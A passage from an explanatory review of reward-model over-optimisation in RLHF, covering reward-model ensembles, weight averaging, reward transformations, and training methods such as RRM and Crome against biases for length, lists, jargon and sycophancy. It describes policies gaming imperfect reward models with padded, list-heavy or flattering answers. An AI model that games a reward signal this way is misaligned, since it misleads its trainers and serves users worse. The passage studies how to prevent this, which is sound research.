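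Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use an approach from operations research. The standard cautious method trains the policy for the worst rewards within some tolerance of the reward model's scores. This was too pessimistic, with a peak gold reward of 0.79 against 1.20 for plain PPO. Their alternative minimises regret, the gap between the policy's reward and what the best policy would have earned under the same hypothetical rewards. It adds a bonus for answers that score well but that the policy seldom gives, which discourages the policy from concentrating on the current top-scoring answer. The fairest comparison is with GRPO, the policy-gradient method it builds on, which uses a group's average reward as the baseline. The new method's gold reward peaked at 1.43, about 13 percent above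 GRPO's 1.27.

### Refreshing the reward model

Collecting new comparisons in batches as the policy changes, as Ziegler and colleagues recommended, is known as iterated RLHF, and it is also a remedy for over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve predicts if a developer covers a distance d in k equal rounds. Each round contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and together the rounds give

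gold reward = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

The last term is the gain from refreshing. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single run has lost all its gains by d = 7.4. Four rounds covering the same distance would end at 5.1, almost four times the single run's peak of 1.36. This prediction is optimistic because it assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that distances add up, and it must fail for very short rounds. Refreshing also leaves a unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the selection wasted on ordinary noise.

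Ye and Benton ran a practical test on current models. Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 gradings, and they measured how much of the resulting gain a regularly updated proxy could recover with fewer expert gradings.

| How the proxy was updated | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| New grading instructions in its prompt | up to 35% of the gain, 50 times fewer gradings | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
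| Fine-tuning on the expert's written judgements, small budget | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| The same with a larger budget | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Changing the prompt helped little after the first round, and for Haiku it did no better than the original prompt with early stopping. Fine-tuning worked much better, but only when the proxy learned from the expert's written reasoning. Ye and Benton also trained a conventional reward model for Qwen on the expert's numerical scores alone, with as much data as in the larger budget. Each refresh made it agree with the expert again, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps each time. Refreshing a scalar reward model therefore does not prevent over-optimisation if the rounds are long. The expert in these experiments was a model, and they ran each method only once or twice.

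New labels are expensive, and two groups have tried to keep the reward model up to date without them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and retrains a small part of it at every step. Each training pair consists of the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest for a prompt. This raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 percent on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, and by 6.3 percent on Reddit summaries, compared with the same policy-gradient method without these updates.

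In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) sort the policy's new answers by whether they score above or below the average expected for the prompt, discard those near the average, and train the reward model to widen the gap between the two groups. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0 to 77.3 percent. Policies trained with it improved their win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 30.2 to 33.9 percent.

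Both methods improved the final policy, but the labels come from the reward model's own scores. If it scores a padded answer well above a good short one, both methods will train it to widen that gap.

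## Do several reward models resist exploitation better than one?

A policy that exploits a reward model exploits the errors of that particular network. A second network, trained on the same preference pairs from a different random start, may make different errors, so an answer with an inflated score from one may get an ordinary score from the other. An ensemble scores every answer with several reward models and combines the scores, which helps only to the extent that the models' errors differ.

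### Equal accuracy, different scores

Reward models that are equally accurate on held-out preference pairs can score a trained policy's answers very differently. This happens because many scoring rules fit the same preference data but differ on text unlike anything in it, a problem researchers call underspecification.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) tested whether several reward models resist exploitation better than one in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained 15 T5 language models from scratch, five each with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model into a reward model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models at each size.

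Two of the tasks used human preference pairs. One was summarising Reddit posts, with data from Stiennon and colleagues, and the other was replying helpfully in a conversation, with data from Anthropic. The third task was writing factually accurate summaries of news articles. Its reward models learned from labels on whether one text supports another, rather than from comparisons between answers.

The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data. The 3-billion-parameter ones for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The team then used one reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries and had the others score its choice. The chosen summary scored 2.21 points higher than a random draw under the model that picked it, 1.96 points higher under reward models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 points higher under those from other pretraining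 runs. The gain was therefore about a quarter smaller when measured by a reward model with different pretraining. For the smallest models it was about a fifth smaller, so greater size didn't help.

Given the same 64 summaries, two reward models from one pretraining run ranked the same summary first 43 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for two from different runs. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries agreed less and less, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models came from different pretraining runs.

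### What an ensemble gains

Before combining scores, a developer has to give the reward models a common zero, which preference data don't supply. Otherwise one of five models might score every answer to some prompt 3 points lower than the others do. That doesn't affect a ranking by the mean, because every answer loses the same amount. But the minimum would nearly always come from that one model, so the other four would have little effect on the ranking. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each preference pair, which pulls the scores for every prompt towards zero.

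They tried four ways of combining five scores: the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. Suppose one answer gets scores of 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and another gets 0.8 from every member. The first answer has the higher mean, 1 to 0.8. The second scores higher under the other three rules, because they discount a high score that only one member gives.

The cautious rules did not do much better. The figures below are for best-of-64 on Reddit summaries and show how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the reference model.

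| Reward model used to choose | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining, mean | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining, mean | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Five with different pretraining, minimum | 72.7% | 84.1% | 88.3% |

Scoring each response by the minimum of the reward models' scores worked slightly better than using the mean for the smallest models and slightly worse for the others. Varying the pretraining seed across the reward models mattered more than the choice between minimum and mean. At 3 billion parameters, five reward models with the same pretraining seed added 2 points to the win rate, while five with different pretraining seeds added almost 5.

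The table also shows that five models of 770 million parameters each, or 3.85 billion in total, did about as well as a single model of 3 billion, which needs similar computing power. Someone who already has a larger pretrained model could therefore use that instead. Ensembles compare better under stronger optimisation. In reinforcement learning on the same task with the weakest KL penalty, the five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining led to an average reward of 2.04 from the evaluator, against 1.73 for the single larger model.

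The benefit under reinforcement learning depends heavily on β, the strength of the KL penalty. These are the evaluator's average rewards for policies trained to be helpful assistants, using the smallest reward models and the mean of their scores:

| β | Single model | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
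| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The three columns are nearly the same while the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. As the penalty weakens, the policy trained on a single model collapses. The ensemble with varied pretraining peaks higher and then falls much less. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, neither kind of ensemble showed a decline on this task within the range tested.

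Those figures probably overstate how well all the methods work, because the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models and may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also prompted Google's PaLM 2, which had not been trained on that data, to compare answers. Ensembles still beat single models, but PaLM 2's judgements showed more over-optimisation, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from the reference model.

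### Errors that every member shares

In the preference data for helpfulness, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly half for policies trained with three of the five individual reward models, and for the policy trained with the ensemble of all five.

With the ensemble, Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. Labellers had slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying, but the policy took both far beyond anything in the data. On the news task, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary with less information has fewer chances to be wrong, and every reward model rewarded this. Ensembles helped only slightly on that task, and varying the pretraining made little difference.

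Combining scores can't remove an error that all the members make. The cautious rules don't help either, because they depend on disagreement. Members tend to disagree about close comparisons, but far from the training data they may all extrapolate the same way. If five reward models have each learned that longer summaries are better, all five will give a high score to a summary twice as long as any in their training data. The standard deviation of their scores will be small, which makes the score look reliable even though none of the models was trained on summaries that long.

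### The more optimistic experiment

Two months earlier, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that ensembles practically eliminate the problem. They used Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same data with different seeds. In some runs, the team flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

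With best-of-n, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold reward by about 30 percent when the labels were clean and about 75 percent when they were noisy. The reward did not decline, even at 12,500 draws, when the ensemble used its minimum score or subtracted a multiple of the variance from the mean. Using the plain mean led to over-optimisation with noisy labels. Under PPO, the minimum and variance-adjusted scores reduced the decline, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which reduced performance considerably.

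With noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold during a PPO run that optimised their mean, as the policy found answers that some members overrated. It grew by only about 20 percent under a cautious rule that penalised the variance.

The labels are probably the main reason the two teams reached such different conclusions. Random flips favour no particular kind of answer, so what a reward model mislearns from them depends largely on chance, and an ensemble is good at cancelling out such errors. Human errors tend to be systematic. If labellers short of time favour longer summaries, every model in the ensemble learns to favour length. Coste and colleagues' models could also have shared errors, but their setup had no built-in source of them as strong as a human habit.

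The teams also optimised their policies to different degrees. Coste and colleagues ran PPO for 3,000 steps and recorded the gold reward along the way. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for 20,000 steps at each KL penalty, because a policy measured partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward available at its distance from the reference model. Longer training gives a policy more opportunity to find errors that ensemble members share. So the optimistic result seems right for errors that differ by chance, but it is weak evidence about shared ones.

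### Averaging weights instead of scores

Scoring an answer with five reward models takes five times the memory and computation. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), short for "weight averaged reward models", avoids this by averaging the models' weights instead of their scores. Each weight in the final network is the mean of the corresponding weights in the separately trained models, so a developer still trains several models but runs only one.

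Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can be combined by averaging their weights, because the shared start keeps those weights close together in a region where averages also perform well. Without a shared start, a neuron that responds to rudeness in one network may occupy the same position as one that responds to length in another, since a network's neurons can swap places without changing its output. Averaging two such networks would blend unrelated detectors.

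Ramé and colleagues found that, on test data unlike the training data, a reward model made by blending the weights of two others was at least as accurate as the same blend of their accuracies. If one model gets 70 percent of pairs right and the other gets 74 percent, the network halfway between them should get at least 72 percent. This property, linear mode connectivity, fails for networks trained from scratch, even if they start from the same random weights. The team trained the final scoring layer first, with the rest of the network frozen, so that a random layer wouldn't distort the pretrained features.

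The models also have to differ, or combining them would not help. The runs used different data orders and slightly different learning rates and dropout rates (dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training). Some also began from different checkpoints of the earlier supervised fine-tuning. Averaging checkpoints from a single reward model run takes less compute, but it gave worse results because late checkpoints are too alike and early ones are too inaccurate. However, WARM requires shared pretraining, so it can't use the differences between pretraining runs that helped most in the *Helping or Herding?* experiments.

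Weight averaging has another advantage when some training labels are wrong. Ramé and colleagues found that an ensemble memorised the corrupted pairs, while weight averaging reduced the memorisation. A toy network shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature of the text affects the score through the product of two weights, one that detects the feature and one that passes it on. In one run out of five, both weights are 1 because that run memorised a mislabelled pair. In the other four, both are 0. Averaging the five scores leaves 1/5 of the feature's effect. Averaging the weights makes each weight 1/5, which leaves 1/25 of the effect. A feature that all five runs learned keeps its full effect under both methods.

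In summarisation experiments, a policy trained with WARM beat a policy trained with a single reward model 79.4 percent of the time, as judged by the team's "preference oracle". This comparison doesn't show how WARM would fare against a full ensemble. Averaging more models, up to ten, raised quality and delayed the collapse during training but did not prevent it. Google later used weight-averaged reward models to train its open Gemma models.

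### Combining rewards for different qualities

The members of these ensembles are all meant to measure the same quality. Developers also combine reward models that measure different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, usually in a weighted sum. A very high score on one can then make up for a poor score on the other, so the policy may get the highest total by inflating whichever score is easier to inflate.

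Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed replacing each score r with

u = log sigmoid(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, sigmoid(r − r_ref) is the probability that a person prefers the answer to the reference answer. If "good" means better than the reference answer, u is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good.

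The logarithm comes from the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(u/β). With β = 1, that factor is the probability that the answer is good. By Bayes' rule, sampling from the resulting policy is then equivalent to sampling from the reference model and keeping only the good answers. Adding two transformed rewards multiplies the two probabilities, which gives the probability that an answer is good in both respects if the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and answer.

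Take two answers from the paper's own example:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating the reference on helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Chance of beating the reference on harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Sum of raw scores, relative to the reference | 2.2 + 2.2 = 4.4 | −0.2 + 4.6 = 4.4 |
| Sum of transformed rewards | −0.21 | −0.81 |
| Chance of being good in both respects | 0.81 | 0.45 |

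The two answers have the same raw total, although B is more likely than not to be less helpful than the reference. The transformed rewards favour A by a factor of 1.8. If the policy learns to write a version of B with a 99.99 percent chance of beating the reference on harmlessness, B's raw total rises to 9.0, and the optimal policy under the raw rewards favours it over A by a factor of about 100. The transformed total hardly changes, because B's chance of being good in both respects cannot exceed 0.45.

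The transformation also helps with a single reward model. When an answer's chance of beating the reference rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, its relative probability is multiplied by 10 under the raw score but by only 1.01 under the transformed one. No reward model can reliably tell such answers apart, so most of that tenfold preference would be noise. The transformed reward also never rises above zero, and this upper limit rules out the catastrophic failure from heavy tails that Kwa and colleagues described.

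The reference answer has to suit the prompt. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they set the reference score at the estimated 85th percentile of the scores of 64 sampled answers. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference gave worse results than raw scores, because the zero point of a raw score is arbitrary. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference.

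With a small PaLM 2 policy and reward models of 220 million parameters, the transformed rewards led to higher win rates than raw ones at every KL distance. The policy also used fewer lists and was less likely to advise consulting a professional. When the team combined helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed sum beat the best weighted sum of raw scores. Close to the reference model, where there is little over-optimisation, the advantage seemed to come from better balance between the two qualities. The advantage was much larger at greater KL distances, where the policies trained on raw scores were exploiting errors in the reward models.

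All of this limits how much the policy gains from exploiting an error, but it doesn't correct the error. An answer that wrongly scores well above the reference still gets nearly the full reward. The transformation also doesn't affect best-of-n with a single reward model, because it keeps the answers to a prompt in the same order.

### A limit on averaging

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2026) proved how much an ensemble can gain from more members. They treated each reward model as a random draw from all the models that a training procedure might produce. The expected reward, r̄, is the average over infinitely many draws. The mean score of n models differs from r̄ by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as with any average of independent draws.

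To extend the proof from scores to policies, the team showed that if two reward functions are close on answers from the reference model, their optimal policies earn similar gold rewards. So as n grows, the gold reward of a policy trained on the ensemble's mean approaches that of a policy trained on r̄, at a rate of 1/√n. If the reward models are unbiased, r̄ is the gold reward and the policy approaches the best one possible. But if they share a bias, r̄ contains that bias, and adding more reward models brings the policy closer to the optimum for the wrong reward.

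The table uses the best-of-100 example from the previous section, where quality and error vary equally. It shows the average quality of the ensemble's pick when the members' errors are fully independent and when half of each member's error variance is shared by all members.

| Members | Independent errors | Half of the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 1.98 |
| 25 | 2.46 | 2.03 |
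| Unlimited | 2.51 | 2.05 |

If the reward models share half their error, an ensemble of five gives about three quarters of the maximum benefit of ensembling. Coste and colleagues saw a similar levelling off in practice, with little difference between four members and five.

Unbiasedness is a strong assumption, because members trained on the same preference pairs share any errors in the labels and any accidents of which pairs were sampled. The theorem also assumes that rewards are bounded, that the policy reaches its optimum, and that the members' rewards are combined by taking the mean. The constant in front of 1/√n can grow exponentially as β falls, so a developer can't determine from the rate alone how many members to train. Monteiro Paes and colleagues relied on the earlier ensemble experiments and ran none of their own.

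*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM in a setting where the better answers also tended to carry an unwanted bias, so the reward models all learned to favour both. Under PPO, the share of biased answers rose to 100 percent with WARM, and it rose faster than with two other robustness methods, InfoRM and RRM. WARM also improved the answers most in other respects, with a win rate above 90 percent, compared with 64 and 70 percent for the other two. This is expected from the toy network, because weight averaging preserves whatever all the runs have learned, good or bad.

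### Cheaper variants

Newer methods try to get the benefits of an ensemble with about the same computing resources as one model. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave a single reward model three final layers, each producing its own score. With a reward model of 1.3 billion parameters, this reduced the fall in gold reward they saw under standard PPO. The scores are less varied than those from separate models, because the three layers use the same internal features and can differ only in how they weigh them.

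In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) build the variety into the network's layers. They copy its feed-forward layers into eight "experts". One expert is always active, and a router chooses among the other seven for each token. After training the model on preference data, they use a weighted average to merge the experts into one ordinary network. Training takes about twice as long as for a standard reward model, but scoring takes the same time, while a four-model ensemble takes 4.04 times as long.

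In tests with the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, policies trained with their best version beat those trained with a standard reward model on 36 percent of prompts and lost on 21 percent, with the rest tied. Against policies trained with a four-model ensemble that used the mean score, they won on only 22 percent and lost on 18 percent. The standard reward model was a weak baseline, since it agreed with human labels on only 44.6 percent of helpfulness pairs, which is worse than guessing.

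In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) have one model give each answer a range of plausible scores, described by a mean and a standard deviation. They measure uncertainty by how much an answer's range overlaps with those of other answers, and subtract a multiple of that uncertainty from the reward. They tested this method against ensembles of five reward models, using 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reward models and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. GPT-4o mini compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

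| Reward model | Steps before the win rate peaked | Peak win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Five models, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Five models, minimum | 896 | 50.3% |
| One model with uncertainty | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles postponed the decline but did little to raise the peak. They were also poor at recognising unfamiliar text. The spread of their scores was about the same for ordinary chat as for mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese, whereas the new model's uncertainty was clearly higher on the unfamiliar material. However, the new model's measure of uncertainty can miss the answers that a policy will produce once it has found a serious error in the reward model. Such an answer scores far above all the others, so its score distribution overlaps with almost none of theirs. Unless its standard deviation is also very large, it counts as nearly certain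 and isn't penalised.

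## What do reward models mistake for quality?

Every member of an ensemble learns from the same preference pairs, so averaging their scores can't remove the errors that come from those pairs. Many of these errors concern style. People often choose answers that are long, use lists, sound confident or agree with the user, and a reward model can learn to reward these features even where they add nothing.

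### How a feature comes to earn reward

A preference pair records which answer won but not why. *RRM*, a Google DeepMind paper (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), points out that if the longer answer wins 80 percent of the time, a reward model can reach 80 percent accuracy just by counting tokens.

When a feature and quality always rise and fall together in the training data, no amount of that data can separate them. Suppose the score is a × quality + b × length, and length equals quality in every training answer. Only the sum a + b affects the predictions on those answers, so a model with a = 1 and b = 0 fits as well as one with a = 0 and b = 1. But the second model would give its highest score to the longest text a policy could write.

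Real correlations are looser, so the data include pairs in which the shorter answer won. But length is much easier to detect than accuracy. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tracked individual training pairs over several passes through the data and found that the reward models' predictions stayed close to 50/50 on most of them. The confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, and when they were wrong, the shorter answer had nearly always won.

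Optimisation can turn a slight preference into a constant habit, even if the reward model measures people's preferences correctly. Suppose people choose a list over an equally good paragraph 60 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the list an advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Given two such answers, best-of-n always picks the list. The KL-regularised optimum multiplies the odds of a list by e^(0.41/β), which is about 3,300 at the β of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used. A policy that used lists in 8 percent of its answers before training would use them in more than 99 percent afterwards, even though people chose the paragraph 40 percent of the time.

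### How much of the reward is length

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three preference datasets. WebGPT consists of human comparisons of answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical questions, and RLCD contains conversations in which a model was prompted to write the better or the worse answer.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
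| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

In the WebGPT data, the longer answer won only slightly more than half of the comparisons, yet the reward model's scores closely followed length. For the last row, the team sorted answers into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT it rose by almost nothing, so nearly all of the policy's higher reward came from longer answers. The Stack answers were already close to the length limit before PPO, which probably explains part of why their figure is better.

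The team then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length. Judges simulated with OpenAI models preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56 percent of the time on WebGPT, 59 percent on Stack and 64 percent on RLCD. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58, 58 and 63 percent.

Length alone doesn't quite explain the judges' choices. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48 percent. The policy trained with a length reward averaged only 118 tokens but won 56 percent. Removing the KL penalty lowered that policy's win rate to 53 percent on WebGPT, and from 64 to 51 percent on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty ruled out repetition and padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to get longer. If so, the length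 reward accidentally produced some real improvement.

These were small models from 2023, but in 2026 Huang and colleagues still listed length, markdown formatting and emojis among the patterns that policies exploit.

One remedy is to remove pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often. Singhal and colleagues tried this, and the results varied widely by dataset. It worked well on Stack, where the correlation with length disappeared and the resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average and beat the ordinary PPO policy 57 percent of the time. On WebGPT the correlation also disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6 percent, so the reward model had learned little besides length. On RLCD the correlation hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing also requires the developer to know which feature to balance.

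### Real tastes and accidents of the data

Some of these features earn reward because people like them, and others because they happened to occur alongside something people liked. Telling the two apart requires comparing answers that differ in one feature and little else.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The team compared the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting were in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The team tested four open reward models and three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

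The reward models' preference for lists largely reflects a real human preference. The models chose the list version 89.5 percent of the time, but people liked lists about as much, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 percent of pairs. Their preference for jargon looks more accidental. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time. But when jargon was the main difference between two answers, people liked it less than those labels suggested, perhaps because jargon in the training data came with expertise. The reward models still favoured jargon in these pairs and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of them, which is worse than chance. The results for vagueness were similar.

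Across the five features, having more of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

Better data can remove an accidental bias, because people don't want the feature once they see it in isolation. But if people really do like the feature, more data will only measure that preference more precisely, and the developer has to decide how far to cater to it.

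It is less clear whether reward models mistake sycophancy for quality. The LLM judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, people chose it about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. But the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choices, so their choices on individual pairs had little relation to people's.

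The human figure of 50 percent may also be too low. The prompts were generated opinions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the people judging the answers hadn't expressed those opinions. Being flattered differs from watching a chatbot flatter someone else, so users could favour agreement more when they rate answers to their own opinions.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models on new pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature added. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy, because the models hadn't been choosing those features more often than people did, and the new training overcorrected. To penalise a feature directly, a developer has to know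 that the reward model overvalues it. Two methods from Google DeepMind try to work without that knowledge.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

The first method is Liu and colleagues' robust reward model training (RRM). Its central idea is that a response's quality depends on the prompt, while its style mostly doesn't. For example, a neat list of reasons why the sky is blue is useless as an answer to a question about eggs, even though its formatting hasn't changed.

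Take two training examples. One asks how long to boil an egg, and the other asks why the sky is blue. In both, a list beat a plain sentence. RRM adds pairs like these:

| Prompt | Pair | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | List about eggs, sentence about eggs | List wins (the original pair) |
| Egg | Sentence about eggs, list about the sky | Sentence wins |
| Egg | List about the sky, sentence about the sky | Tie |

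In the second row, the list is the worse answer, so a reward model that only detects lists ranks the pair wrongly. In the third row, neither answer is useful, so the list should earn no reward.

For each original example, the method borrows both answers from each of two other randomly chosen examples. Each of the example's own two answers, which are relevant to its prompt, beats each of the four borrowed ones, which gives eight pairs. The borrowed answers form six more pairs among themselves, all ties. So each original pair can produce 14 new pairs without any new labelling.

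The added pairs make a feature such as list formatting much less predictive of which answer wins. Suppose 60 percent of winning answers and 40 percent of losing answers are lists, independently of each other. Among original pairs with exactly one list, the list wins 69 percent of the time. When the added pairs are included and a tie counts as half a win, that figure falls to 51 percent. The same happens with length, emojis or an opening phrase, whether or not anyone has noticed them.

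Most of the new pairs are too easy for a reward model to learn much from. Liu and colleagues therefore first trained an ordinary reward model, ran it on a random half of the new pairs, and kept those on which its probability was off by at least 0.2. This increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The pairwise reward model, built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, reads both answers together and gives the probability that the first is better.

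Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs with known winners, rose from 80.6 to 84.2 percent. Most of the gain came from the benchmark's hard chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5 to 65.6 percent, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that there was less to correct in mathematics and code because style matters less there.

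The change was clearer in the chosen answers. With best-of-64, their average length fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770, but their win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 still rose from 57.6 to 63.0 percent. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 40.5 to 62.8 percent with best-of-64 and from 33.5 to 52.5 percent with DPO.

Correcting for length alone gives much of this benefit. ODIN, an older method that learns separate scores for length and quality and uses only the quality score, reached 48.3 percent in the same DPO test. It scored 8.39 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, against RRM's 8.31. The tied pairs also mattered little, since leaving them out lowered the adjusted win rate by less than a point and slightly raised the MT-Bench score.

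A better test of the main claim uses a feature that nobody would think to correct for. Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10 percent of the winning answers in the training data, and then to between 5 and 50 percent of a policy's candidate answers, chosen at random. Best-of-n with the ordinary reward model favoured answers with the phrase, and RRM was less affected by it.

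Singhal and colleagues had tried a simpler form of random pairing a year earlier. It lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.55–0.72 to 0.35–0.43 without reducing accuracy. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that RRM's additions are effective.

RRM can still leave a bias towards lists, because none of the pairs it adds compares two relevant answers. The original pairs remain in the training set, and in the example above lists still win 69 percent of those. A network could therefore fit all of the data by checking relevance first and then favouring lists among the relevant answers, which are the only kind a competent policy writes. The fall in length shows that this doesn't fully describe what happens in practice.

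The method also does little against sycophancy. The borrowed answers can expose stock flattery such as "Great question!" because it is the same under any prompt. But an answer agrees with the user only in relation to what the user wrote, so once the method moves it to another prompt, it is just off topic.

### Changing one quality at a time

Crome, the second Google DeepMind method, does compare relevant answers. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from the assumption that a few qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, cause an answer to be good, while a much larger and unknown set of features only accompanies them. A language model can list the first group even if nobody can list the second. The method has five steps:

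1. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a question with its two answers and names five qualities that a good answer needs.
2. For each quality, it rewrites the winning answer to be worse in that respect alone, and the losing answer to be better. The better version wins each new pair.
3. The method takes pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, puts them under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
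4. As in RRM, an ordinary reward model helps to select the new pairs that it gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. The final reward model trains on everything that remains, about 3.5 times as many pairs as the original 60,000.

The paper's example is a request for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The losing answer named greenhouse gases but didn't explain how they cause warming.

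| Question | First answer | Second answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | Original winner: the gases "trap heat in the atmosphere" | Same table, but the gases "make the sky brighter" | First wins |
| Global warming | Original loser, with an explanation of trapped heat added | Original loser | First wins |
| Unrelated | Either answer from the row above | The other answer | Tie |

The two answers in the first row have the same format and nearly the same length, so only their content can explain the label. In the second row, the better answer is also longer because it includes an explanation, so that pair alone would teach the reward model to favour length as well as explanation. The tie removes the reward for length by requiring the same two answers to score equally when neither is relevant.

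For a tie, the training loss is −½[log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d)], where d is the gap between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap is zero, and rises to 1.13 at a gap of 2, whichever answer scores higher.

Srivastava and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model, RRM and Crome on the same data. These are the results for pairwise reward models built on Gemma 2 9B:

| Accuracy | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
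|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the training dataset | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

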